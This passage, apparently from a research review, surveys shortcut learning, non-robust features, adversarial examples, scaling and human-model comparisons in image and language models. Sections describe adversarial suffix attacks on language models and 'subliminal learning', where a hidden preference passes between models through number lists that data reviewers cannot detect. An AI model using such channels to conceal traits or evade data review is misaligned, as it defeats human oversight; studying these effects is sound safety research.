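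The training data also has to contain exceptions to the shortcut. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, when two sentences share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. The test pairs break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists." Accuracy improved with both more pretraining text and more parameters. A model without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than chance. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 62.5% in its base size and 71.4% in its large size. RoBERTa, which has the same design but about ten times as much pretraining text, scored 74.1% and 77.1% at the same two sizes.

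These gains came from very few examples. Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs had a first sentence that contained every word of the second but did not imply it. When Tu and colleagues removed the pairs that most clearly broke the pattern, most of the pretrained models dropped to near chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. On a harder test, where swapping two words changes a question's meaning, larger models gained little, and all stayed below 43%. The researchers suspect that these exceptions are too complex to learn from the 247 examples in the training data.

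Image models follow a similar pattern. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) finds that larger models and more pretraining data both improve robustness, although transformers pretrained on a smaller dataset did much worse than convolutional networks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) finds that pretraining on more images can reduce reliance on misleading features, but that some models lose part of the benefit after further training on a narrower dataset. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that larger models were more robust on tasks that were difficult to learn, and smaller models on tasks that were impossible to learn. This fits the same account, since a large model can't replace a shortcut with genuine evidence if it can't learn to use that evidence.

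Reliance on shortcuts may depend more on the kind of object than on the model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much 89 image models depended on misleading cues for each class of object. Dependence varied widely between classes, but the models tended to do poorly on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

### No steady trend in newer models

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison at modern scale. In post-training, developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant by training it on many separate collections of example conversations. Each collection teaches some intended behaviour along with accidental patterns. In the data for Tülu 3, an open model, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding exercises. The finished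 model sometimes answers a formally worded question about language by writing code.

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same example conversations. Murray and colleagues measured three accidental patterns in each version: shorter answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, no introduction when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function", and a particular format for solving maths problems that came with a character's backstory. All three versions had learned the patterns. The smallest followed them most consistently, but the researchers saw no obvious trend with size. Later reinforcement learning weakened some patterns and strengthened others.

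They also built a tool that searches for inappropriate behaviour in commercial models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Among the 75 strongest candidates the tool returned for each model, unwarranted contradictions of the user made up 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 39% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Unwanted computer code made up 28%, 15% and 32% respectively. The tool keeps only the worst cases it finds, so these percentages do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

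Results are similar for models that answer questions about images. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 misleading patterns from real mistakes, such as taking someone who is walking with ski poles to be skiing. For each pattern, they kept the original image and generated ten new ones with the same misleading cue. On the original images, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, although they scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary images. Llama 3.2 scored lower on the originals at 90 billion parameters (31.5%) than at 11 billion (37.9%), while Qwen 2.5 scored higher at 32 billion (37.9%) than at 7 billion (33.9%).

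Across the 15 models tested on the benchmark, accuracy on ordinary images correlates with accuracy on the generated misleading ones at about 0.79, so better models handled the misleading images better. But the gap between the two scores barely shrank as models improved (a correlation of about −0.26). On the original images, capability made little difference, with a correlation of 0.17. That result is hard to interpret, though, because Yang and colleagues chose the originals from the mistakes of one strong model, GPT-4o, which then scored only 15.3% on them.

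Models can also use grammar as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, another open language model, on facts from several subject areas, giving each area its own sequence of parts of speech. They then asked about the same facts using a sequence from a different area. Accuracy fell by 0.51 in the model with 1 billion parameters (from 0.93 to 0.42), by 0.41 at 7 billion and by 0.54 at 13 billion. The larger models understood paraphrases within a subject area better, but they depended on the grammar about as much as the small one.

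Some shortcuts appear without deliberate training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to judge solutions to maths problems and included the user's opinion of each solution. When the opinions were mostly wrong, the average AUC was 0.113, meaning the models usually rated a wrong solution above a right one. Deleting the opinions raised the average AUC to 0.619. The models had between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, but the published averages do not separate them by size, so they don't show whether the larger models relied more on the opinions.

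### Do shortcuts only look easy to name?

People can recognise nearly all of these shortcuts once somebody points them out. They can see a water background, find the word "elucidate" in a question and notice that a user has offered an opinion. A linguist can describe and look for a sequence of parts of speech, though few readers would notice one unprompted. The evidence on shortcuts therefore mostly concerns bad reasons for a decision rather than unrecognisable ones, and a model could rely on more of these shortcuts without becoming harder to understand.

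The way researchers find shortcuts may explain part of this. Sagawa, Tang, Shaib and their colleagues chose a cue and then tested for it. Yang and colleagues began with 11,225 mistakes by GPT-4o and asked the model whether a misleading feature could explain each one. It proposed a feature for 1,717 of them. Human reviewers accepted 194, and 124 survived a test with images generated from written descriptions, about 1% of the original mistakes. Most of the rest were probably ordinary errors, but the benchmark could not include a cue that nobody could put into words. The search tool of Murray and colleagues has a similar limit, because it builds its prompts from attributes written in plain English. With the method of Matton and colleagues, users can remove a shortcut only if they already know what it is.

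Later papers can make a shortcut sound easier to name than it was. Geirhos and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use the metal token as their example from the pneumonia study, although Zech and colleagues had found that a network could identify the hospital without the token.

A shortcut can work even if people cannot name it. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes images with specially designed noise added. Networks trained on these images perform terribly on normal ones, and researchers believe the networks learn the noise as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues mention that ordinary photographs also contain fine patterns that predict the label but are almost invisible to people.

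Murray and colleagues found a mistake in a commercial model that nobody has yet explained. Asked "Is 2+5=7?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said no in all 20 attempts. It also rejected most other sums of small numbers, with exceptions where the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. But it never said no to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". The researchers tried dozens of wordings and saw no clear pattern of grammar or formatting, so people can easily describe the mistake but not what triggers it.

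Some evidence suggests that models do not rely on a large number of such hidden cues. Tülu 3's training data is public, and when Murray and colleagues traced the model's odd behaviour back to that data, the causes were often simple. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because about 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims about inventors in the same format. Removing those examples, or adding true claims that the model should accept, made the mistake less common. However, the tracing method relies on written descriptions, so it is better at finding causes that are easy to describe than other causes.

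No study here measures how many shortcuts people fail to name. Researchers could estimate this by balancing a test set for every known cue and measuring how much accuracy a model still loses on data from a new source. Part of the loss would come from harder cases, and the rest would put a rough upper limit on the effect of unnamed cues. Repeating the test for each new model would matter more than a single estimate, because developers can fix the shortcuts they can describe. Those that remain could therefore become harder to name with each generation, even if training produced the same mix of shortcuts as before.

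## Do patterns that people cannot perceive drive decisions, and does scale remove them?

Some of the patterns that change a model's decision are too faint for people to see. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, a model that correctly labels a photograph "dog" can label an altered copy "cat", even though the two look identical to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these mistakes come largely from the data, whereas many researchers had regarded them as quirks of the models. Ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, so models learn them. Later experiments mostly support this. Larger models often resist small changes better, but size alone has not made them reliable.

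### What makes a feature non-robust

The definitions are simplest for two classes, so let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1.

- **Useful:** the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0. The feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs.
- **Robustly useful:** the average of y · f(x + δ) is at least γ, for some γ > 0, even when δ is the most damaging change within a set limit.

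A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

For example, a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is on average 0.02 units above its midpoint in cat pictures and 0.02 below it in dog pictures, where one unit is its standard deviation. Each number alone is a poor guide to the animal, but if the numbers vary independently, their sum identifies it about 87% of the time, and the average of y · f(x) is 0.74. Shifting every number 0.04 units towards the other animal's average changes the average of y · f(x) to −0.74, and the sum is then wrong about 87% of the time. If one unit is 60 brightness levels out of 255, this shift is only 2.4 levels. Real pixels don't vary independently, so real patterns must be more intricate, but they can also be fragile because many small changes add up.

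Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, even a fragile one. In adversarial training, developers alter each training image to increase the model's error as much as possible within a set limit on the size of the change, then train the model to classify the altered image correctly. A feature that such a change can reverse no longer helps, so the model learns to rely on it less.

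### Stripped images and wrong labels

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained model's last internal representations of the two images matched. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Any features the first model ignored therefore came from an unrelated image and should not help predict the label. They then trained a new model on the adjusted images in the ordinary way.

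As a control, they built another set of images by the same procedure from an ordinary model, which preserved its non-robust features.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 70.9% |
| Stripped of non-robust features | Ordinary | 85.4% | 21.9% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.0% |

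The experiment shows that changing the data alone can make a model partly robust, so the weakness does not come only from the training method. However, the stripping was incomplete. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different limit on the attack in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The adversarially trained model kept 61.6% accuracy, but the model trained on stripped images kept only 2.0%. Their analysis suggests that the model trained on stripped images had learned non-robust features again.

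The other experiment kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones useless. Ilyas and colleagues picked a new label at random for each image, altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary model gave it that label, and saved it under the new label. The resulting images look mislabelled to a person. A new model trained on them correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would score 10%. When the experiment was repeated with larger photographs in nine animal groups, the new model scored 87.9%.

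The alterations might have added traces of the new class that a robust model could also detect. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one. Visible features now consistently indicated the wrong class, so a model that used them would do worse on ordinary images. The model still classified ordinary images with 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the animal photographs.

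The experiment shows that the faint patterns predict labels in new, unaltered images and are not just accidents of one training set. The alterations also changed the original model's answers, so that model's decisions depend on the patterns. But the new models had no reliable visible features to use, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary model relies on the faint patterns when it has both.

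### Are they real features?

Some adversarial examples have nothing to do with predictive patterns. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one model but not others, and a model trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs" and estimated how common they are. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting weights, then measured how much each alteration changed the copies' combined output. An alteration that adds a real predictive pattern should change the copies' output too.

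Successful attacks were less likely to leave the copies almost unaffected when larger changes were allowed. When each pixel value could change by only one level out of 255, about 64% of successful attacks changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. That share fell to 40% at three levels, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight. Most of the smallest successful changes therefore exploit a weakness in one model, while larger ones mostly alter predictive patterns.

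People can recognise neither bugs nor non-robust features, but bugs are probably less important in everyday decisions. Crawford and colleagues built examples designed not to fool the copies. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes restored the original answer about 86% of the time for these examples, compared with 4.5% for standard adversarial examples. A training method that makes models less sensitive to small changes in their weights reduced the number of bugs but did not increase the size of the change needed to alter predictive patterns.

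Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of training. They built image sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained models on them to classify images, match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then measured how well each model's representations worked for classification and divided the result by what the same training method achieved with ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.65 after training on labels but 0.14 after training to remove noise. Robust features scored 0.88 and 0.86 respectively.

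Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one kind of training. However, they extracted those features from models trained on labels, so their test would miss any different faint patterns that models trained in other ways may use. Even if a pattern helps only with classification, it can still determine what a classifier decides.

A third possibility is that many non-robust features are fragments of things people do recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that a model may respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as a cat's whiskers, and that a tiny change can reverse this response. They trained models on the mislabelled images and tested them on images in which only robust features were useful. The models should have done no better than chance if the two kinds of feature were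 unrelated.

With randomly chosen labels, the CIFAR-10 model scored 21% to 23% on most of these test sets, compared with 10% for guessing. In the stricter version, where visible features pointed to the wrong class, it scored 11% to 14%. On the nine animal groups, scores in the stricter version were 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing. At least some non-robust features therefore overlap with visible ones, though the scores are too low to show that most do.

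This overlap could make a model look easier to understand than it is. An importance map might highlight the whiskers when the model was responding to fine detail within them that the viewer cannot see.

### Faint patterns in unaltered images

Adversarial examples show the effect of changing a faint pattern on purpose. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such patterns also affect ordinary decisions. It compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Both models were right on 66.1% of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.6%. Only the ordinary model was right on 10.0%, which suggests that non-robust features helped it there. Only the adversarially trained model was right on the other 4.3%, where non-robust features may have misled the ordinary one.

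Zhang and colleagues then removed fine detail from the photographs, using a kind of blurring that other work has found makes models' errors more like people's. The ordinary model now correctly classified 31.8% of the photographs that only the robust model had classified correctly before. With stronger blurring, its accuracy on the photographs that it alone had classified correctly fell from 100% to 23.7%. Selecting the photographs this way probably exaggerates both effects, because the ordinary model started at 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so its accuracy could only move in the direction observed. Photographs on which two models disagree are also likely to be close calls, so any disturbance could change how a model classifies them.

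Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by moving fine detail between photographs. They took the detail from photographs that had misled the ordinary model and combined it with the coarse structure of photographs that both models had classified correctly. The ordinary model repeated the original wrong answer for only 0.17% of these combinations, but did so 99.9% of the time when the researchers put the detail back with its own coarse structure. The detail evidently misleads the model only in combination with the rest of its photograph, which makes it harder to explain to people because there is no separate pattern to show them.

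In medicine, these patterns can be valuable as well as risky. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the mislabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. The new model scored 81.6% at detecting pneumonia in X-rays, where guessing would score 50%, and 59.2% at classifying tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when the slides were distorted with blur, noise and similar effects, the adversarially trained model scored 45.8% and the ordinary one 24.9%. The images were 32 pixels wide, so the size of the trade-off may differ at the resolution doctors use.

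Developers who judge models by their accuracy on familiar data therefore have a reason to keep non-robust features, even though people cannot recognise them.

### What a larger model changes

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of scale and robustness in images. Across 238 training runs, the researchers varied model size and the number and quality of computer-generated training images. The models they used to measure the trend had between 6 million and 316 million parameters. Every run used adversarial training, so the study does not show how scale affects robustness without it.

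The researchers fitted their results to a formula for the model's error:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. With perfect generated images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%.

The study's best model, a large adversarially trained one, classified 73.7% of images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to eight levels out of 255. This was about three points above the previous record. On unaltered images its accuracy was 93.7%, while the best ordinary models score nearly 100%.

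To understand the predicted limit on accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered images that still fooled their best model. Three of the researchers classified these images correctly about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of those, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model.

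The result suggests that when adversarial training succeeds, the changes that can fool a model become more visible to people, although the three raters were from the team that ran the study and are not a representative sample. Even after removing the 727 unclear images, the researchers put the model's accuracy at 79.5%, well below people's 96.5%.

Scaling alone is an impractical way to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. That is up to a billion times the computation used to train their best model, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate applies only if training methods do not improve, and the researchers themselves call for more efficient algorithms and better designs.

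Larger models also do better when the changes are random or plainly visible. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured how often models failed on images with random changes, masks, added objects and other distortions. The average failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. It was nearly 50% for some small models and below 15% for the largest. But the average did not include changes too small to see that were chosen to make the models fail, so it doesn't show that larger models stop using non-robust features.

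Zhang and colleagues made a more direct but much smaller comparison, using unaltered photographs. They tested ordinary and robust versions of three main models. The ordinary version alone was right on 12.3% of photographs for ResNet-18, the smallest model, 10.0% for ResNet-50 and 9.4% for a wider ResNet-50. The robust version alone was right on 4.9%, 4.3% and 4.3%. Overall accuracy rose from about 70% to 78%. These changes are consistent with a slightly smaller role for non-robust features in larger models, but each comparison also used a different robust model, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

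### Language models under attack

Attackers can change a language model's answer by adding strings of text that look meaningless to people. This is not an exact equivalent of an imperceptible pixel change, because readers can see the added text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on two families of models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to classify text, then searched for a short string that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one when added to the end of the text.

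For models without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when models had to judge which of two words was longer.

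During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust, although each example took more computation. They were also often better at resisting kinds of attack they had not trained on. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker still gained an advantage at every model size tested, but a smaller one against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually be harder to attack than to defend. This projection comes from models far smaller than today's best, and it depends on developers continuing to train against attacks.

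In both images and text, then, a larger model is better at learning robustness when its training asks for it.

### Patient race in X-rays

Some signals that people cannot perceive are still robust. The networks in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98, even on scans from hospital systems they had not trained on. Radiologists generally consider this task almost impossible. Since the networks' only task was to predict race, whatever cue they found drove their decisions. This result does not show whether a model that diagnoses disease uses the same cue.

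Gichoya and colleagues tested possible sources of the signal one at a time. When they clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide information about bone density, networks still predicted race with AUCs of about 0.95. Average brightness in different tissues predicted race no better than chance. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached an AUC of only 0.65. Networks trained on scans from a single hospital or type of equipment could still predict race, so differences between machines did not explain the result.

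Networks could also predict race from severely degraded images. Those trained on X-rays that kept only fine detail still performed well when radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. Networks trained on blurred X-rays also did well until the blur became extreme. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as from the whole image. Networks did better than chance even with X-rays reduced to four pixels by four.

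An importance map would help little here, because the cue is not confined to one part of the image. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing racial information from medical images may be impossible. Their tests used noise, blur and missing regions instead of worst-case changes, so they don't establish that the cue is robust in the formal sense, but they do show that a signal people cannot see can survive a lot of ordinary image damage. A model trained to ignore fragile patterns could therefore keep using such a signal.

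Gichoya and colleagues could not find any specific features that explained the networks' accuracy, but they suggest that several features in combination might be partly responsible.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Text can also carry information that its readers do not notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigate when this happens. In the procedure they describe, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

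A person reading the lists would find no mention of cats. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the places where the teacher and the student would have chosen different digits. Excluding those places from training removed the effect.

The effect is fragile in the open models that Nief and colleagues tested. They trained the students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. In Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, the preference for wolves was strongest at a middle rank. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead.

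The surrounding text mattered just as much. One student model was trained with an opening instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen.

In subliminal learning, unlike with non-robust features, the unrecognisable pattern is in the training data rather than in the question the model later answers. A readable name can activate the preference. But someone who approved the training data by reading it would see no sign of the preference, and someone who tested the student model with a different opening instruction might also miss it.

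These experiments do not show whether subliminal learning grows stronger or weaker as models become more capable. Cloud and colleagues found it more reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models than in the less capable open models. However, they trained the GPT models through OpenAI's commercial service, which does not disclose its training procedure, so the procedure could explain the difference.

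## Do more accurate image models use the same visual evidence as people?

Researchers often cannot list the features an image model uses, so they compare how the model and people respond to the same pictures. They mainly use three measures. Shape bias shows whether shape or texture decides the answer when the two conflict, error consistency shows whether people and models fail on the same pictures, and importance maps show which parts of a picture matter to each. Shape bias has risen close to the human level in some large models. Errors have become more human-like on some tests but not others, and the importance maps of the most accurate models match people's less well than those of less accurate models. All three measures have flaws, and part of the apparent divergence comes from how the measures are calculated.

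### Shape against texture

Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. The standard set has 1,280 of these images in 16 categories. Researchers leave out the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, then count how often an observer names each cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

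When a picture's shape and texture suggest different objects, people choose shape over texture 96% of the time on average. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, does so 21% of the time. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared ResNet-50 with larger and newer models and measured accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures.

| Model | Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
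|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 1.3 million labelled photographs | 21% | 56% |
| ViT-L, a transformer | 14 million labelled photographs | 42% | 73% |
| CLIP, 80 wordings of each label | 400 million images with text | 57% | 71% |
| CLIP, one wording of each label | The same | 80% | 55% |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 4 billion images | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | Generating pictures from text | 99% | 71% |

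CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. Imagen normally generates pictures, but Jaini and colleagues turned it into a classifier. They added noise to a picture, had Imagen restore it under each possible label, and chose the label that gave the restoration closest to the original.

Shape bias mostly rises with scale in this table, but not always with accuracy. The two CLIP rows describe the same model. Using more wordings raised its accuracy by 16 points and lowered its shape bias by 23. Jaini and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. When they added noise to the test pictures too, its shape bias reached 78%, but its accuracy fell to 43%.

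Models that answer questions about pictures fall in between. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found scores of about 53% to 74% when they asked such models to choose a label. Changing only the instructions could move the score as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The vision part of the model kept information about both shape and texture, but the language part tended to suppress one of them. The wording of the instructions influenced which one the model used to decide.

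A model does not need to be huge to rely on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports shape-based vision in models trained on 0.28 million to 1.5 million images with a programme that imitates how human sight develops.

The score can mislead because it ignores every picture for which the model names neither cue. A model that named the shape in 12 pictures and neither cue in the other 1,188 would score 100%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that some of the "textures" contain outlines of the object they came from. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised ordinary models' scores about as much as retraining them on stylised pictures did. The score therefore depends partly on how much texture surrounds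 the object. It also covers only pictures in which the cues conflict. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the shape and the fur both indicate a dog, so a model with a high shape bias may still be using the fur.

### Mistakes on the same pictures

If a model uses the same evidence as people, it should find the same pictures difficult. To measure error consistency, researchers record whether a person and a model each classified a picture correctly. Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong. Two unrelated observers would also agree on some pictures, so the usual score, Cohen's kappa (κ), corrects for chance:

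κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two accuracies are p and q, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. Chance agreement is then 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they share 10 of their 20 mistakes, both are right on 70 pictures and both are wrong on 10, so observed agreement is 0.80 and κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means that their mistakes overlap as much as expected by chance.

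*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet. On cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, slightly lower than the 0.080 for AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not make more human-like errors on cue-conflict images or line drawings, but they did on silhouettes, where ImageNet accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in κ. On ordinary photographs, more accurate networks made less human-like errors, but this is weak evidence because only two people took part, and people and networks alike were right about 96% of the time.

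The networks agreed with one another more than people did on all three kinds of altered picture. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Shared training data may explain this. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that different designs trained on the same pictures agreed more than copies of one design trained on different pictures. Agreement among models may therefore reflect shared shortcuts rather than human-like features.

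The 2021 study was much larger, with 52 models, 90 people and 85,120 human answers to 17 sets of altered pictures. People were more accurate than the models on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. On these five, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, which included changes to colour, contrast and orientation, the best models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

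Models trained on large datasets often made more human-like errors. CLIP and a model trained on 940 million images came close to the human level of κ on sketches. But Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, scored poorly on κ even though it was more accurate than people overall.

The later models that Jaini and colleagues tested also improved less on κ than on shape bias. Shape bias rose from 21% in ResNet-50 to 87% in ViT-22B, while κ across the 17 sets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Imagen reached a κ of 0.31.

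The difference between the five sets and the twelve fits the first part of Olah's curve, where models become more human-like until they reach human ability. But κ would tend to stop rising at that point even if models kept using the same evidence as people.

### A ceiling that falls as models improve

If a person gets 80% of pictures right and a model gets 90% right, the two must differ on at least 10% of the pictures. Chance agreement is 0.74, so κ can be at most (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.62. The ceiling drops further as the model improves and the person stays at 80%:

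| Model's accuracy | Highest possible agreement | Chance agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 68% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 85% | 77% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 81% | 79.4% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A model with 99% accuracy reaches this ceiling if the person also misclassifies the one picture in 100 that the model gets wrong. κ is then only 0.08, even though the model's errors are as human-like as they can be.

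*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a simple interpretation for two equally accurate observers. If one copies the other's result on 30% of pictures and otherwise succeeds or fails independently, κ is 0.3. When their accuracies differ, κ reflects both the copying rate and the difference in accuracy. Many comparisons in the 2021 study were between people and models with very different accuracies, while people's accuracies were closer to one another. This gave pairs of people an advantage in κ that did not come from making the same mistakes.

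κ is also noisy. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval covers about 0.2, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to those results, people still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. But every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours', so the data could not establish a precise ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and accuracies of about 75%, and no higher than 90%.

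The gap between people and models therefore seems real, but a κ that levels off or falls as models improve is weak evidence that the models are starting to use different features.

The same caution applies to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which tested newer models on unfamiliar pictures. Models trained on images from the web have already seen blur and noise, so the researchers designed six stranger distortions. For example, they rebuilt a picture as a mosaic of other photographs, scattered stickers over it, or divided it into a checkerboard of bright and dark squares. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people, who could view each picture for 2.5 seconds.

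The best model was far more accurate than the best person on stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and checkerboards, and about as accurate on the other three distortions. κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that better performance now indicates "less human-like" vision, and they think the models very probably used background pixels.

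If κ has stayed in the same range, the results support the weaker conclusion that the models' mistakes have not become more human-like as accuracy has improved, but have not clearly become less so. The ceiling on κ also lowers the scores of models that outperform people. The researchers did not change the backgrounds to check whether the models relied on them. When they trained one model on the same distortions, its accuracy on pictures covered in stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, which shows that the distorted pictures contain information models can learn to use. They suspect that the extra accuracy came from features people would not use.

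### Which parts of a picture matter

Importance maps do not depend on mistakes, so the ceiling on κ does not affect them. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses maps of human judgments from an online game called ClickMe. Players highlight the parts of a photograph that they think identify the object, and a network tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. The game has produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

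Fel and colleagues compared these with maps from 84 networks. For each pixel, they calculated the gradient, which is how much the network's output would change if the pixel changed slightly. They ranked the pixels of each picture by importance, correlated the network's ranking with people's, and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the rankings of one group of people and another.

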